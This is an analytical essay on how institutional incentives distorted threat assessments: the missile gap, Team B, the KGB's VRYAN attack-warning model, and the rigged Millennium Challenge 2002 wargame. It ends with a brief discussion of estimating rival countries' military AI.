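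By then the worry had shifted from bombers to missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on the same type of rocket. In December the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but in mid-1961 it had four launchers.

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 2011), a CIA history, gives the later forecasts by agency. Each figure below is a prediction of the number of ICBM launchers in mid-1963. The later count for that date was 91.

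| Agency | February 1960 | August 1960 | June 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 640 | 700 | 550 |
| State Department | – | 400–700 | 200–450 |
| CIA director or agreed estimate | 350–450 | 400 | 150–300 |
| Army and Navy | 350 | 200 | 100–200 |

The missile gap ended in September 1961, when US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers and expected little growth in the following months.

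### Who estimated high

The Air Force, which flew the bombers and was building most of the American ICBMs, gave the highest figure every time. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The estimate of August 1960 carried 36 dissenting footnotes, and Parkinson and Potter write that these supported the "short-term interests of the individual services". The Air Force's figures implied that by mid-1961 Soviet planners could be highly confident of damaging most of the Strategic Air Command's bases in a first salvo. The Army's and Navy's figures implied that Soviet missiles could devastate cities that year but not the bomber force. The Air Force's forecast made a strong case for immediately spending more on bombers and missiles.

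The agencies' estimates only partly matched their interests. The State Department had no weapons to buy and still estimated high. The Navy estimated low, even though a higher estimate would have made bomber bases look more vulnerable and strengthened the case for its Polaris missile submarines. The CIA had no missile force of its own, yet its director's preferred figure in August 1960 was more than four times the later count. Institutional interest explains the ranking of the agencies' estimates better than it explains the error they all made.

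The shared error came partly from how the estimators weighed the risks of being wrong. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on CIA estimates in those years, recalls that they leaned towards the worst plausible case because an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean more defence than necessary. They almost never considered that Soviet programmes might partly be a response to American ones, in which case an exaggerated estimate could help produce the threat it described.

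US analysts also filled gaps in the evidence by assuming the Soviets would do what Americans would have done. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls this mirror-imaging and traces the forecasts of Soviet missile output to calculations of what US industry could build. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence, but because their assumptions differed, they forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

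Garthoff considers the CIA the agency least influenced by institutional interest. But the CIA was his former employer, and the Army and Navy made more accurate ICBM estimates. How the agencies interpreted a pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959 does support part of his case. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly took it as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force concluded that the missile already worked and was being deployed.

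### Congress, contractors and the 1960 election

In 1956, Senator Stuart Symington, the first civilian head of the Air Force, held three months of hearings on air power. The hearings ended with a warning that the Soviet Union would gain strategic superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money. General Curtis LeMay, then head of the Strategic Air Command, told the senators that if the Soviet Union was stronger, "he may feel that he should attack". According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the administration sped up B-52 bomber production until estimates of the Soviet bomber force came down. When the CIA lowered its figures for the Soviet Bison bomber that November, it couldn't mention the secret U-2 spy plane, and some members of Congress questioned its motives.

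The same thing happened with missiles, more publicly. In 1959 the defence secretary told Congress that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what Soviet leaders intended to build instead of what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson called the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, before two committees to explain why "the yardstick" had changed. Dulles spent much of a day defending the lower estimate, which was still far too high.

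He came back angry and set up a task force of about 30 analysts. Until then, the CIA's intelligence directorate had the equivalent of 10 to 12 people trying to locate Soviet ICBMs. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites but hadn't shared the data behind it with the agencies' joint missile committee, so the committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to demand it from his own service. A working group then reviewed about 95 locations. It confirmed only the known test range and rated four others possible and none probable.

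Weapons makers who advised the CIA helped lower its estimate of the Soviet missile threat, even though they might seem to have had the most to gain from a large one. An advisory panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, with members from Sylvania, other firms and the armed services, met in August 1959. It had expected 30 to 40 Soviet ICBM tests by then but found 25, so it rejected the idea of a Soviet crash programme, though it still thought 400 to 500 missiles possible by late 1962. Contractors also told CIA analysts what it took to deploy American missiles, and the analysts used this to work out that a Soviet force of 500 could need up to half a million construction workers. They saw no sign of such a workforce. This evidence doesn't show what the same companies told Congress when they were seeking contracts.

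The low estimates stayed secret while Air Force generals argued publicly for the high ones. Senator John F. Kennedy, an Air Force supporter, campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) says the issue influenced the result, but the election was so close that almost any issue could have. Kennedy received an intelligence briefing during the campaign, but it couldn't have settled the matter because, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, conclusive satellite evidence came only in late 1961. The internal review in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) acknowledges that the estimates contributed to the scare but attributes it mainly to the shock of Soviet successes in 1957.

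In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, President Eisenhower called the bomber gap a fiction and said the missile gap showed every sign of being another. Five days later, in his farewell address, he said the country needed a large arms industry but warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" by what he called the military-industrial complex. The word "unsought" fits the missile gap, since an Air Force officer could sincerely believe a forecast that favoured his service.

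### Soviet deception and real uncertainty

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted Americans to overestimate Soviet strength. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and that June a CIA paper treated the claim as fact. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, told his handlers in 1961 that the ICBM programme was practically nonexistent.

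American analysts knew that their evidence on Soviet missiles was thin. In a February 1961 briefing note, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, described the evidence on deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but he thought the ICBM was too dangerous to leave unquantified. U-2 planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts couldn't treat a lack of evidence as proof that there were no missiles. The flights ended after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, on its way to photograph suspected missile sites.

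They also didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a handful of their first ICBM and wait for its successor. The first model weighed about 500,000 pounds and used a fuel that crews couldn't keep in the tanks for long. Tests continued anyway and looked like preparation for a large force. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the estimates as "reasonable, although erroneous". That is fair to most of the agencies up to 1960, but hard to extend to the Air Force. In June 1961, with satellite photographs coming in, the Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 1,450 launchers by mid-1966, a number it didn't reach until 1971.

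### The forecasts that were too low

The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought the missile gap had taught people the wrong lesson. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) tests the common belief that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. It compares 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, taken from the defence secretary's annual statements of 1962 to 1972, with later counts. The middle of the predicted range was too high in only two cases, and the top of the range reached the true figure in only nine. For ICBMs, the middle prediction averaged 67% of the actual force. That figure understates the error, because many of the missiles were already in place or under construction when the forecasters wrote. For new construction alone, the actual increase was three times the prediction.

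Garthoff's figures agree. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, and it had 1,371. During the missile gap itself, they had also underestimated the weapons aimed at Europe. In 1960 they thought the Soviet Union wanted about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it built 709. Americans worried most about missiles that could reach America, and assumed Soviet planners had the same priorities.

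These results show that military interests don't always inflate estimates, but interests may still have influenced the forecasts. Wohlstetter's sample starts just after the embarrassment of the missile gap, and he himself suggests that forecasters overcorrected. For much of the period the predictions came from McNamara, who was resisting requests for more missiles, so low forecasts may have suited his office much as high ones had suited the Air Force.

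### Team B

By the mid-1970s, the long run of low forecasts had given the CIA's critics a legitimate complaint. Members of a presidential advisory board asked for an outside panel to review the same secret evidence and write a rival estimate. William Colby, then the CIA director, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The panel, known as Team B, had members who were chosen for their more sceptical view of Soviet aims. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

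Garthoff finds that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong, and that every error overstated the Soviet threat. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B had no evidence that the Soviet Union had found a new way to detect submarines without sound, and treated the lack of evidence as ominous. It also expected Soviet military spending to keep accelerating just after Soviet leaders had slowed its growth.

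The most consequential dispute was over missile accuracy, because an accurate missile can destroy other missiles in their silos. Analysts express accuracy as the radius within which half the warheads land. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked the estimates against Soviet documents. The official American figure for the missiles of the mid-1970s had been 470 metres, and estimates after Team B generally lowered it to about 400. The true figure was 650 to 700 metres, so even the original estimate had overstated Soviet accuracy. For the next versions, American analysts estimated 220 to 280 metres and Soviet planners 350 to 400. A warhead's power against a silo grows roughly with the inverse square of this radius, so the error made each warhead look more than twice as effective as it was. Podvig calculates that the Soviet ability to destroy American silos only barely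 reached in 1991 the level that US intelligence had estimated ten years earlier.

The second team could correct errors in only one direction, because its sponsors had picked its members for their views. A second team is otherwise a sensible remedy for an agency that keeps making the same mistake. Garthoff thinks the team had little direct effect on the official estimates, though it encouraged military intelligence chiefs who already agreed with it. Its conclusions still leaked quickly and reached the public debate.

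### A model of overestimation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, described arms races with equations in which each country arms in response to the other. A small version shows what an overestimate can do. Let x and y be the arms of sides X and Y, and suppose that X always thinks Y has m times as much as it really has. The rates of change are

x′ = 0.5my − x + 1

y′ = 0.5x − y + 1

The first term in each line is the reaction to the rival's perceived strength. The second is the pull of cost, which grows with a country's own stock. The constant 1 stands for ambitions that have nothing to do with the rival's arms. Both sides stop changing when the two rates are zero, which happens at

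x = (4 + 2m) ÷ (4 − m) and y = 6 ÷ (4 − m).

| m | X's arms | Y's arms | What X thinks Y has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 or more | no equilibrium | no equilibrium | – |

Y judges X correctly in every case. Yet when X overestimates by a factor of three, Y ends up with three times the arms it would otherwise have had, and X's officials can cite that growth as proof that they were right to worry. When m is 4 or more, both stocks grow without limit. In the first row, which uses roughly the ratio Wohlstetter found for ICBMs, X falls slightly behind and both sides have fewer weapons.

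The model illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence about history. Its results depend on invented coefficients. For example, if each side reacted with a strength of 0.2 instead of 0.5, an equilibrium would exist for any m below 25.

Wohlstetter's objections apply to the whole approach. He cites a 1958 study in which 50,000 to 60,000 Soviet missiles might drive the West to build half a million, at a cost greater than the American national product. Governments have other uses for money and would stop long before that. A large threat can even discourage a response, as when McNamara argued against a full missile defence because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a Virginia think tank, adds that other countries have often failed to match American restraint. Supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, for example, had promised it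 would stop further Soviet ICBM deployments, but these continued. In the model's terms, these critics think the constant matters more than the reaction.

### Does military AI fit the description?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" is the wrong term for the competition in AI. Scholars normally use it for rivals who raise military spending unusually fast against each other, but military AI was then a small part of defence budgets. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Scharre still saw a danger that competing countries would field systems before testing them properly because they feared coming second.

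Military spending on AI has grown since 2021, so his budget argument is weaker now. His worry about testing has become more pressing, because the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy describes military AI as a race. Richardson's equations could also be applied to that worry. If x and y measured how much testing each side skips, an exaggerated view of the rival's progress could lead both sides to test less, even if neither bought more weapons.

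China is buying military AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined nearly 3,000 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found many private firms and universities among the suppliers, alongside the state-owned arms makers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers in Xi'an had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. But contract notices show what an army wants, and the number of scenarios assessed is little evidence of whether the resulting plans are any good. An analyst who estimated fighting power from either would be repeating the bomber-gap error of projecting a fleet of hundreds from ten Bisons.

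Chinese experts are less confident than talk of an arms race suggests. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) draws on dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in which experts doubt that China's forces have the data, the networks or sufficiently trustworthy systems. Some also worry that AI could escalate a crisis. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts' doubts deserve more attention than the Air Force gave the pause in Soviet missile tests. But articles in open journals may not reflect what Chinese commanders think, and some may be meant for foreign readers.

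中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an October 2026 article from the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, gives a Chinese military view of the US effort. The title means roughly "The US military drives its shift to intelligent warfare with the Maven system". US forces use Maven Smart System to combine intelligence, manage targets and plan operations. Citing foreign media, the article credits Maven with screening more than a thousand key targets in the strikes on Iran and cutting the time from detection to attack to minutes. It then lists four weaknesses: poorer recognition under jamming, urban cover and camouflage; the security risk of storing secret data in one place; commanders overloaded with information; and allied laws that restrict data sharing.

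This account is more balanced than the Air Force's account of Soviet missiles in 1960, but most of its praise repeats foreign reports of American success without questioning them. If Chinese planners rely on such reports, a boast by a supplier or a general could mislead them much as Khrushchev's misled the CIA. The four weaknesses all concern whether Maven works. The account mentions civilian harm only as a constraint on how the software selects forces, and it doesn't mention escalation. However, the same site has carried an essay with a headline about keeping a firm grip on AI's "reins".

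The pressure to assume the worst has returned from the 1950s, along with the rewards for doing so. Officials who underestimate a rival's AI could be blamed for a defeat, while those who overestimate it mostly risk wasting money. The balance between government and industry has changed more. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas competing private companies lead in AI, and that AI changes faster than treaties can be negotiated. The firms that advised the CIA in 1959 could compare Soviet missiles with their own. An AI company that warns about Chinese progress may also be selling the proposed response.

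Military AI is also harder to count than missiles. Satellites disproved the missile gap by photographing launchers, which are large enough to see and count. Later treaties relied on similar physical evidence. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though only one was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show what its software can do or whether any headquarters trusts it. An exaggerated estimate of a rival's military AI could therefore go uncorrected for much longer than the four years it took to disprove the missile gap.

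## The Soviet computer that was meant to warn of a nuclear attack

The American missile estimates at least recorded which agencies disagreed with them. Two decades later the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service, had a computer model that reduced the balance of power to a single number. The number was supposed to warn Soviet leaders when the United States might be strong enough to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of such an attack and praised them when they found some.

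Most public knowledge of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Security Archive published it in 2015 after a 12-year effort, with many passages still blacked out.

### One number for the balance of power

The KGB called its effort RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The advisory board called it VRYAN, adding the word for "surprise", and used that name for both the computer model and the intelligence gathering around it.

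Specialists developed the model in the mid-1970s, and it went into use in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance without such a model. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

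American power always counted as 100. The specialists considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at a score of 60 and would have liked 70. Some in the KGB expected the score to rise as Soviet technology improved, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they couldn't guarantee the country's security. One passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words that would show whose claim this was. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

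A score like this may have appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. They also remembered the German surprise attack of 1941 and had some reason to feel vulnerable. The advisory board cites American simulations in which Soviet forces, caught by surprise, could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required. In late 1983 the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. Those calculations were based on a range of 2,500 kilometres, but the missile's actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

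The weakest part of the design was the assumption that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. The model used relative strength as a proxy for American intentions, but the United States had an overwhelming nuclear lead in 1961 and did not attack. Even a perfectly accurate score of relative strength would have been weak evidence of what the United States intended to do.

### The demand for signs of attack

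In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war. He gave a special institute until November to work out what officers abroad should look for, and refused its requests for more time. The resulting instructions covered NATO's war plans, flows of gold on Wall Street, sales of rare paintings, slaughterhouses and post offices. By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a study by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer of files from the Stasi, East Germany's security service, mentions that the White House parking lot was one of the places to watch.

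In February 1983 Moscow ordered its offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. The rule was sensible, since headquarters can't tell whether a silent office has seen nothing or has stopped looking, but the way Moscow treated the reports undermined it.

None of the political officers in London who worked on the reports believed an attack was near. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and suspected their own office was partly to blame because it had sent alarming material to satisfy the demand. The office kept sending it anyway. In March 1984 it took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. The office also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on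 the list.

KGB cables normally left out specific sources, so a reader in Moscow couldn't tell that a report came from a newspaper. Headquarters praised the blood donor report as especially interesting. It also sent London alarming assessments from elsewhere, including one that treated a NATO plan for better crisis communications as a sign of a coming attack. The reports made headquarters more worried, and it asked for more of them.

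Much of this account probably rests on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. The account isn't entirely one-sided, since the KGB's London office often missed its fortnightly deadline and Moscow had to send reminders. The United States may have unknowingly made things worse. The FBI told the advisory board that American agencies had sometimes used double agents to feed the Soviets material that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack.

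The KGB understood part of the problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a visit that August by Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence. Shapkin warned that a large number of indicators could deceive analysts. He also said that operational units would now get assignments derived from the list of indicators instead of the list itself, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language". This was a good remedy because officers can't easily supply the expected answer if they don't know what it is, but it came a year and a half after London had received detailed instructions.

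### How eager reporting moves a score

A small index with invented numbers shows what such reporting can do. Each part gives Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength.

| Part | Weight | Soviet strength (US = 100) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.5 | 37 | 18.5 |
| Armed forces | 0.3 | 55 | 16.5 |
| Readiness for war | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 1 | | 45 |

Suppose analysts rate Soviet readiness at 10 points. They rate American readiness by counting the signs of preparation that officers send in, at one point each. Every month the officers see 100 ambiguous events, such as lights on late in a ministry. Using their own judgement they forward 20, so Soviet readiness comes out at 10 ÷ 20, or 50% of American readiness. If they forward r signs, the whole index is

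35 + 200 ÷ r.

| Signs forwarded | Soviet readiness (US = 100) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 55 |
| 20 | 50 | 45 |
| 40 | 25 | 40 |
| 50 | 20 | 39 |

If praise from headquarters leads the officers to forward 40 signs instead of 20, the index falls to 40. At 50 signs it crosses the danger line, even though nothing in the United States has changed and the officers' biased reports have only a fifth of the weight. An analyst who knew that officers had doubled their reporting could halve the count and recover the old score. Without sources or context, the analyst can't tell whether the count rose because the enemy was doing more or because officers were more eager to report.

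A very large database can look precise and still be wrong, because adding data doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction. If a database has 40,000 equally weighted elements, each with an independent error of about 10 points, the errors mostly cancel and the average is off by roughly 10 ÷ √40,000, or 0.05 points. But if the people supplying the data also make every element 5 points too low, the average will be about 5 points too low however many elements there are.

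There is too little evidence to blame the real score of 45 on eager reporting. The advisory board writes that even innocuous items entered the "data base", but it didn't know the individual elements or their weights. Economic figures may have mattered far more than embassy gossip. Andropov's technical advisers expected the Soviet Union to keep falling behind the United States in economic power and science, so the decline in the score may have been largely genuine.

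### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year it tested new message procedures, and headquarters practised moving forces on paper from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

According to the advisory board, Soviet air units moved nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter, put aircraft on 30-minute readiness, and from 4 to 10 November stopped all flights except intelligence missions. Moscow also told its officers in Western Europe to check for signs of an impending attack. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the higher Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The board thought he and his colleagues had acted correctly, but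 "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

The evidence connecting this alert to RYAN is circumstantial. Nate Jones, who co-wrote *Forecasting Nuclear War*, points out that Able Archer and the manoeuvres before it included several events from the indicator list, such as a large airlift of troops, protective suits and a new format for nuclear orders. However, the surviving list dates from after the exercise, and Schaefer and colleagues had no RYAN report from November 1983. The clearest examples of bad reporting from London also date from the following spring. By 1987 Soviet observers could describe Able Archer quite calmly, as an exercise in which NATO "simulated" the change from peace to war.

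### How frightened were Soviet leaders?

The first full American assessment, in May 1984, concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was mainly propaganda. Six years later, the advisory board disagreed, saying it believed that leading Soviet figures had genuinely feared a first strike and that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations on a hair trigger. The board also admitted that it was hard to gauge how deeply Able Archer had worried the Soviets.

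In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles uses Eastern European archives and interviews to argue that there was no such fear of the Able Archer exercise. East German officers knew the script beforehand, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. By Miles's account, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise began simulating nuclear use. The Politburo held an emergency session after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mostly with domestic business.

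Miles also cites the night of 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites gave a false alarm of a mass launch of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed it, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Commanders who really expected an attack would probably have questioned him harder.

In a 2013 article, the strategy scholar Dmitry Adamsky called the episode a nuclear crisis and argued that threats meant to deter can, past a certain point, provoke the other side instead. But Miles counts a later chapter of his, "Not Crying Wolf", among the archival studies that reach more cautious conclusions about Able Archer. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in 1983, likewise decided that the Soviets weren't crying wolf, and the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* agrees. The National Security Archive (2018) still rejects the idea of a "non crisis" because the wider confrontation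 raised the risk of war by miscalculation.

Miles has the better evidence on whether the Soviet leadership expected an attack that week. Some of it is weaker than it looks, since retired Soviet officials have little reason to admit to panic and the KGB's archives remain mostly closed. The dates of the alert are also in dispute, because the board says flights were suspended until 10 November. But the Politburo records and the East German papers date from the time, while the case for a near-war relies heavily on Gordievsky's memory of a telegram that historians haven't found. The board is more convincing about the longer trend. Between 1981 and 1984 the Soviet military shortened submarine launch times and rehearsed surviving a surprise attack, which suggests that its fear of one was more than propaganda.

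The board wanted American analysts to give every explanation two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. With RYAN, the KGB focused almost entirely on the harm. It was so afraid of missing an attack that it hardly rewarded anyone for judging one unlikely.

### The model's uncertain influence

Historians can't say how much VRYAN affected Soviet decisions. The advisory board called its influence on the Politburo unclear and found no link between the score and military plans. Miles doubts that RYAN was ready to be used for advising anyone. In October 1983 the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken", and the RYAN work was still under a research institute. Yet according to the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), the KGB used an existing computer program for an assessment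 in early 1981. Both accounts could be true if an older model of national strength was already running while the newer system for spotting an attack was still in development, but the available documents don't settle the question.

So the episode is good evidence that officers will send reports they don't believe when superiors ask for only one kind of answer, but it doesn't show that a distorted score brought the Soviet Union closer to war. People who saw the problem had little power to correct it. The two sceptics in London complained to their chief. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, later called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time", but his service kept contributing to it. Nothing in the published descriptions of the model suggests that it estimated how Americans would react to a Soviet alert, although that reaction could have started the war it was meant to prevent.

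The urgency faded during 1984, when the expected attack did not come. In January 1985 a senior London officer raised RYAN with a friend at headquarters, who answered with what the board calls "a strong Russian expletive". The KGB still ranked RYAN third among its collection priorities in 1989 and did not close it until late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

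## Millennium Challenge 2002 and the move to AI-run wargames

A wargame can go wrong when the organisation paying for it already believes in the plan being tested, much as the KGB's officers in London sent Moscow the answer they knew it wanted. The best-known American example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week exercise against a fictional Gulf state. The US side lost a carrier and more than a dozen other ships near the start. The officers running the game restored most of the ships, then restricted the enemy until the US side won. The Pentagon is now buying AI that can set up, play and repeat such games much faster.

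### What the exercise was meant to test

Congress ordered the exercise, and US Joint Forces Command (JFCOM) ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002. JFCOM, which has since closed, developed ways for the armed services to fight together. According to Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, the exercise took two years to prepare and cost $250 million. About 13,500 service members took part, at 17 simulation sites and nine training grounds where real troops manoeuvred. The American team, Blue, had 350 people, and the team playing the enemy, Red, had 90. The scenario was set in 2007, and most participants thought Red represented Iraq or Iran.

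JFCOM wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information would let US forces win in weeks instead of months. Blue's staff had a database called the operational net assessment, which treated the enemy's politics, economy and army as one system and predicted how pressure on one part would affect the others. It was a forerunner of today's decision-support systems, though people compiled it largely by hand.

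Red's commander was Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general who distrusted these ideas. His *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) quotes JFCOM's plan for analysing the results, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. Major General Dean Cash, who ran JFCOM's experiments, later insisted that he worked hard to make concepts fail and that some did. He may well have meant it, but analysts who followed the written plan had no category for a concept that was wrong.

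Van Riper had played the enemy for JFCOM the year before. In that game the controllers, who act as umpires, told him Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue had never found them. JFCOM then reported to Congress that the game supported its concepts. When Van Riper complained, he was promised an honest game next time. General William Kernan, the head of JFCOM, picked him for Millennium Challenge knowing he was a critic, and said publicly that Red had "the ability to win here".

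### Ten minutes in the Gulf

Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. The Bush administration had just announced a policy of pre-emptive war, so Van Riper expected an attack whatever he did and decided to strike first. Because he knew Blue could intercept electronic messages, he sent sensitive orders by courier and used light signals from the control towers to launch aircraft. Red fired missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives made suicide attacks. By Zenko's count, the attack sank 19 US ships, including the carrier, in five or ten minutes.

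A retired Navy officer with 30 years' experience had worked out the losses from the simulation's results, and his table lists many of the ships as "out of action", which does not always mean sunk. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. In his report, Van Riper quotes their reasoning, which was to find the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise. The controllers later discovered that the software had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. The retired officer then recalculated the losses and removed one cruiser from his list.

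Millennium Challenge 2002 immediately reminded critics of the Japanese navy's 1942 rehearsal for the Battle of Midway. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002), the umpires of that game cancelled the sinking of several Japanese carriers to avoid offending the officers who had written the plan. Japan lost four carriers in the actual battle.

### How free play became a script

Some limits on Red were in place from the start. Red could not begin a major attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because Blue lacked the staff for round-the-clock play. The game also skipped the 17 days before the fighting, when Red had planned to lay mines and attack incoming ships.

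Red faced more limits after the fleet's return. The controllers rewrote the night rules twice in two days, and one version let Blue but not Red start a land battle at night. On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The controllers forbade Red to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops, and told it to leave air defences in the open where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper asked to use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland, and the director refused. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper gave up command of Red and stayed on as an adviser.

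By August the controllers were writing outcomes in advance. Blue couldn't assemble enough force to take four islands, so the controllers had the defenders of two of them surrender. When Blue failed to find Red's commander, the controllers gave Blue his location every day until his planned death on 9 August. Blue also fired 67 more interceptor missiles than the Navy could have owned by 2007.

JFCOM's theory combined diplomacy and persuasion with force, but the game allowed little of either. Blue rejected every ceasefire offer. Van Riper accepted that talks couldn't be allowed to succeed, since the troops were waiting, but he thought refusing even to start them made the game "a pure military exercise". Nearly every state in the region sided with Blue overnight, with no visible effort by Blue's diplomats. Blue bombed all three broadcasting stations in the south, and no independent press asked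 what the public would think.

Civilian harm did come up in the exercise. In one case, according to Van Riper, civilians died because a side effect of a Blue operation cut off their medical care. In another, Blue's commander bombed a store of chemical warheads from the air to spare his own troops, and the controllers ruled that the bombs worked perfectly and hurt nobody. Kernan told reporters about what may be the same strike. He said a weapons planner had picked the wrong munition and the effects on civilians would have been "horrific". If it was the same strike, the controllers' ruling removed its most useful lesson, which was how badly the wrong munition could harm civilians.

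### JFCOM's defence

Kernan and Cash answered the critics in a press briefing, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to rehearse an invasion, and Kernan had their transport aircraft for only 36 hours. He said that a commander facing nerve gas in a real war would wait for it to clear or land troops elsewhere, but he could do neither in the exercise. According to *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog post on the briefing, General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that reviving the fleet allowed 13 more days of experiment.

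Kernan also thought the sinking was partly due to a software error. JFCOM had linked 42 simulation models, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match the real ships, which had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast. This put the simulated fleet within sight of the shore instead of beyond the horizon. Operators had also switched off the fleet's automatic defences because they kept firing at simulated airliners and merchant ships.

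All this justifies refloating the fleet. Nobody would send thousands of troops home because of a simulated defeat, especially one partly caused by a software fault. But the aircraft schedule only required Red to hold its fire for a day and a half, which doesn't justify the surrender of two garrisons a week later. JFCOM could also have recorded the first attack as a result and called the rest training. Van Riper thought the whole exercise should be described as training.

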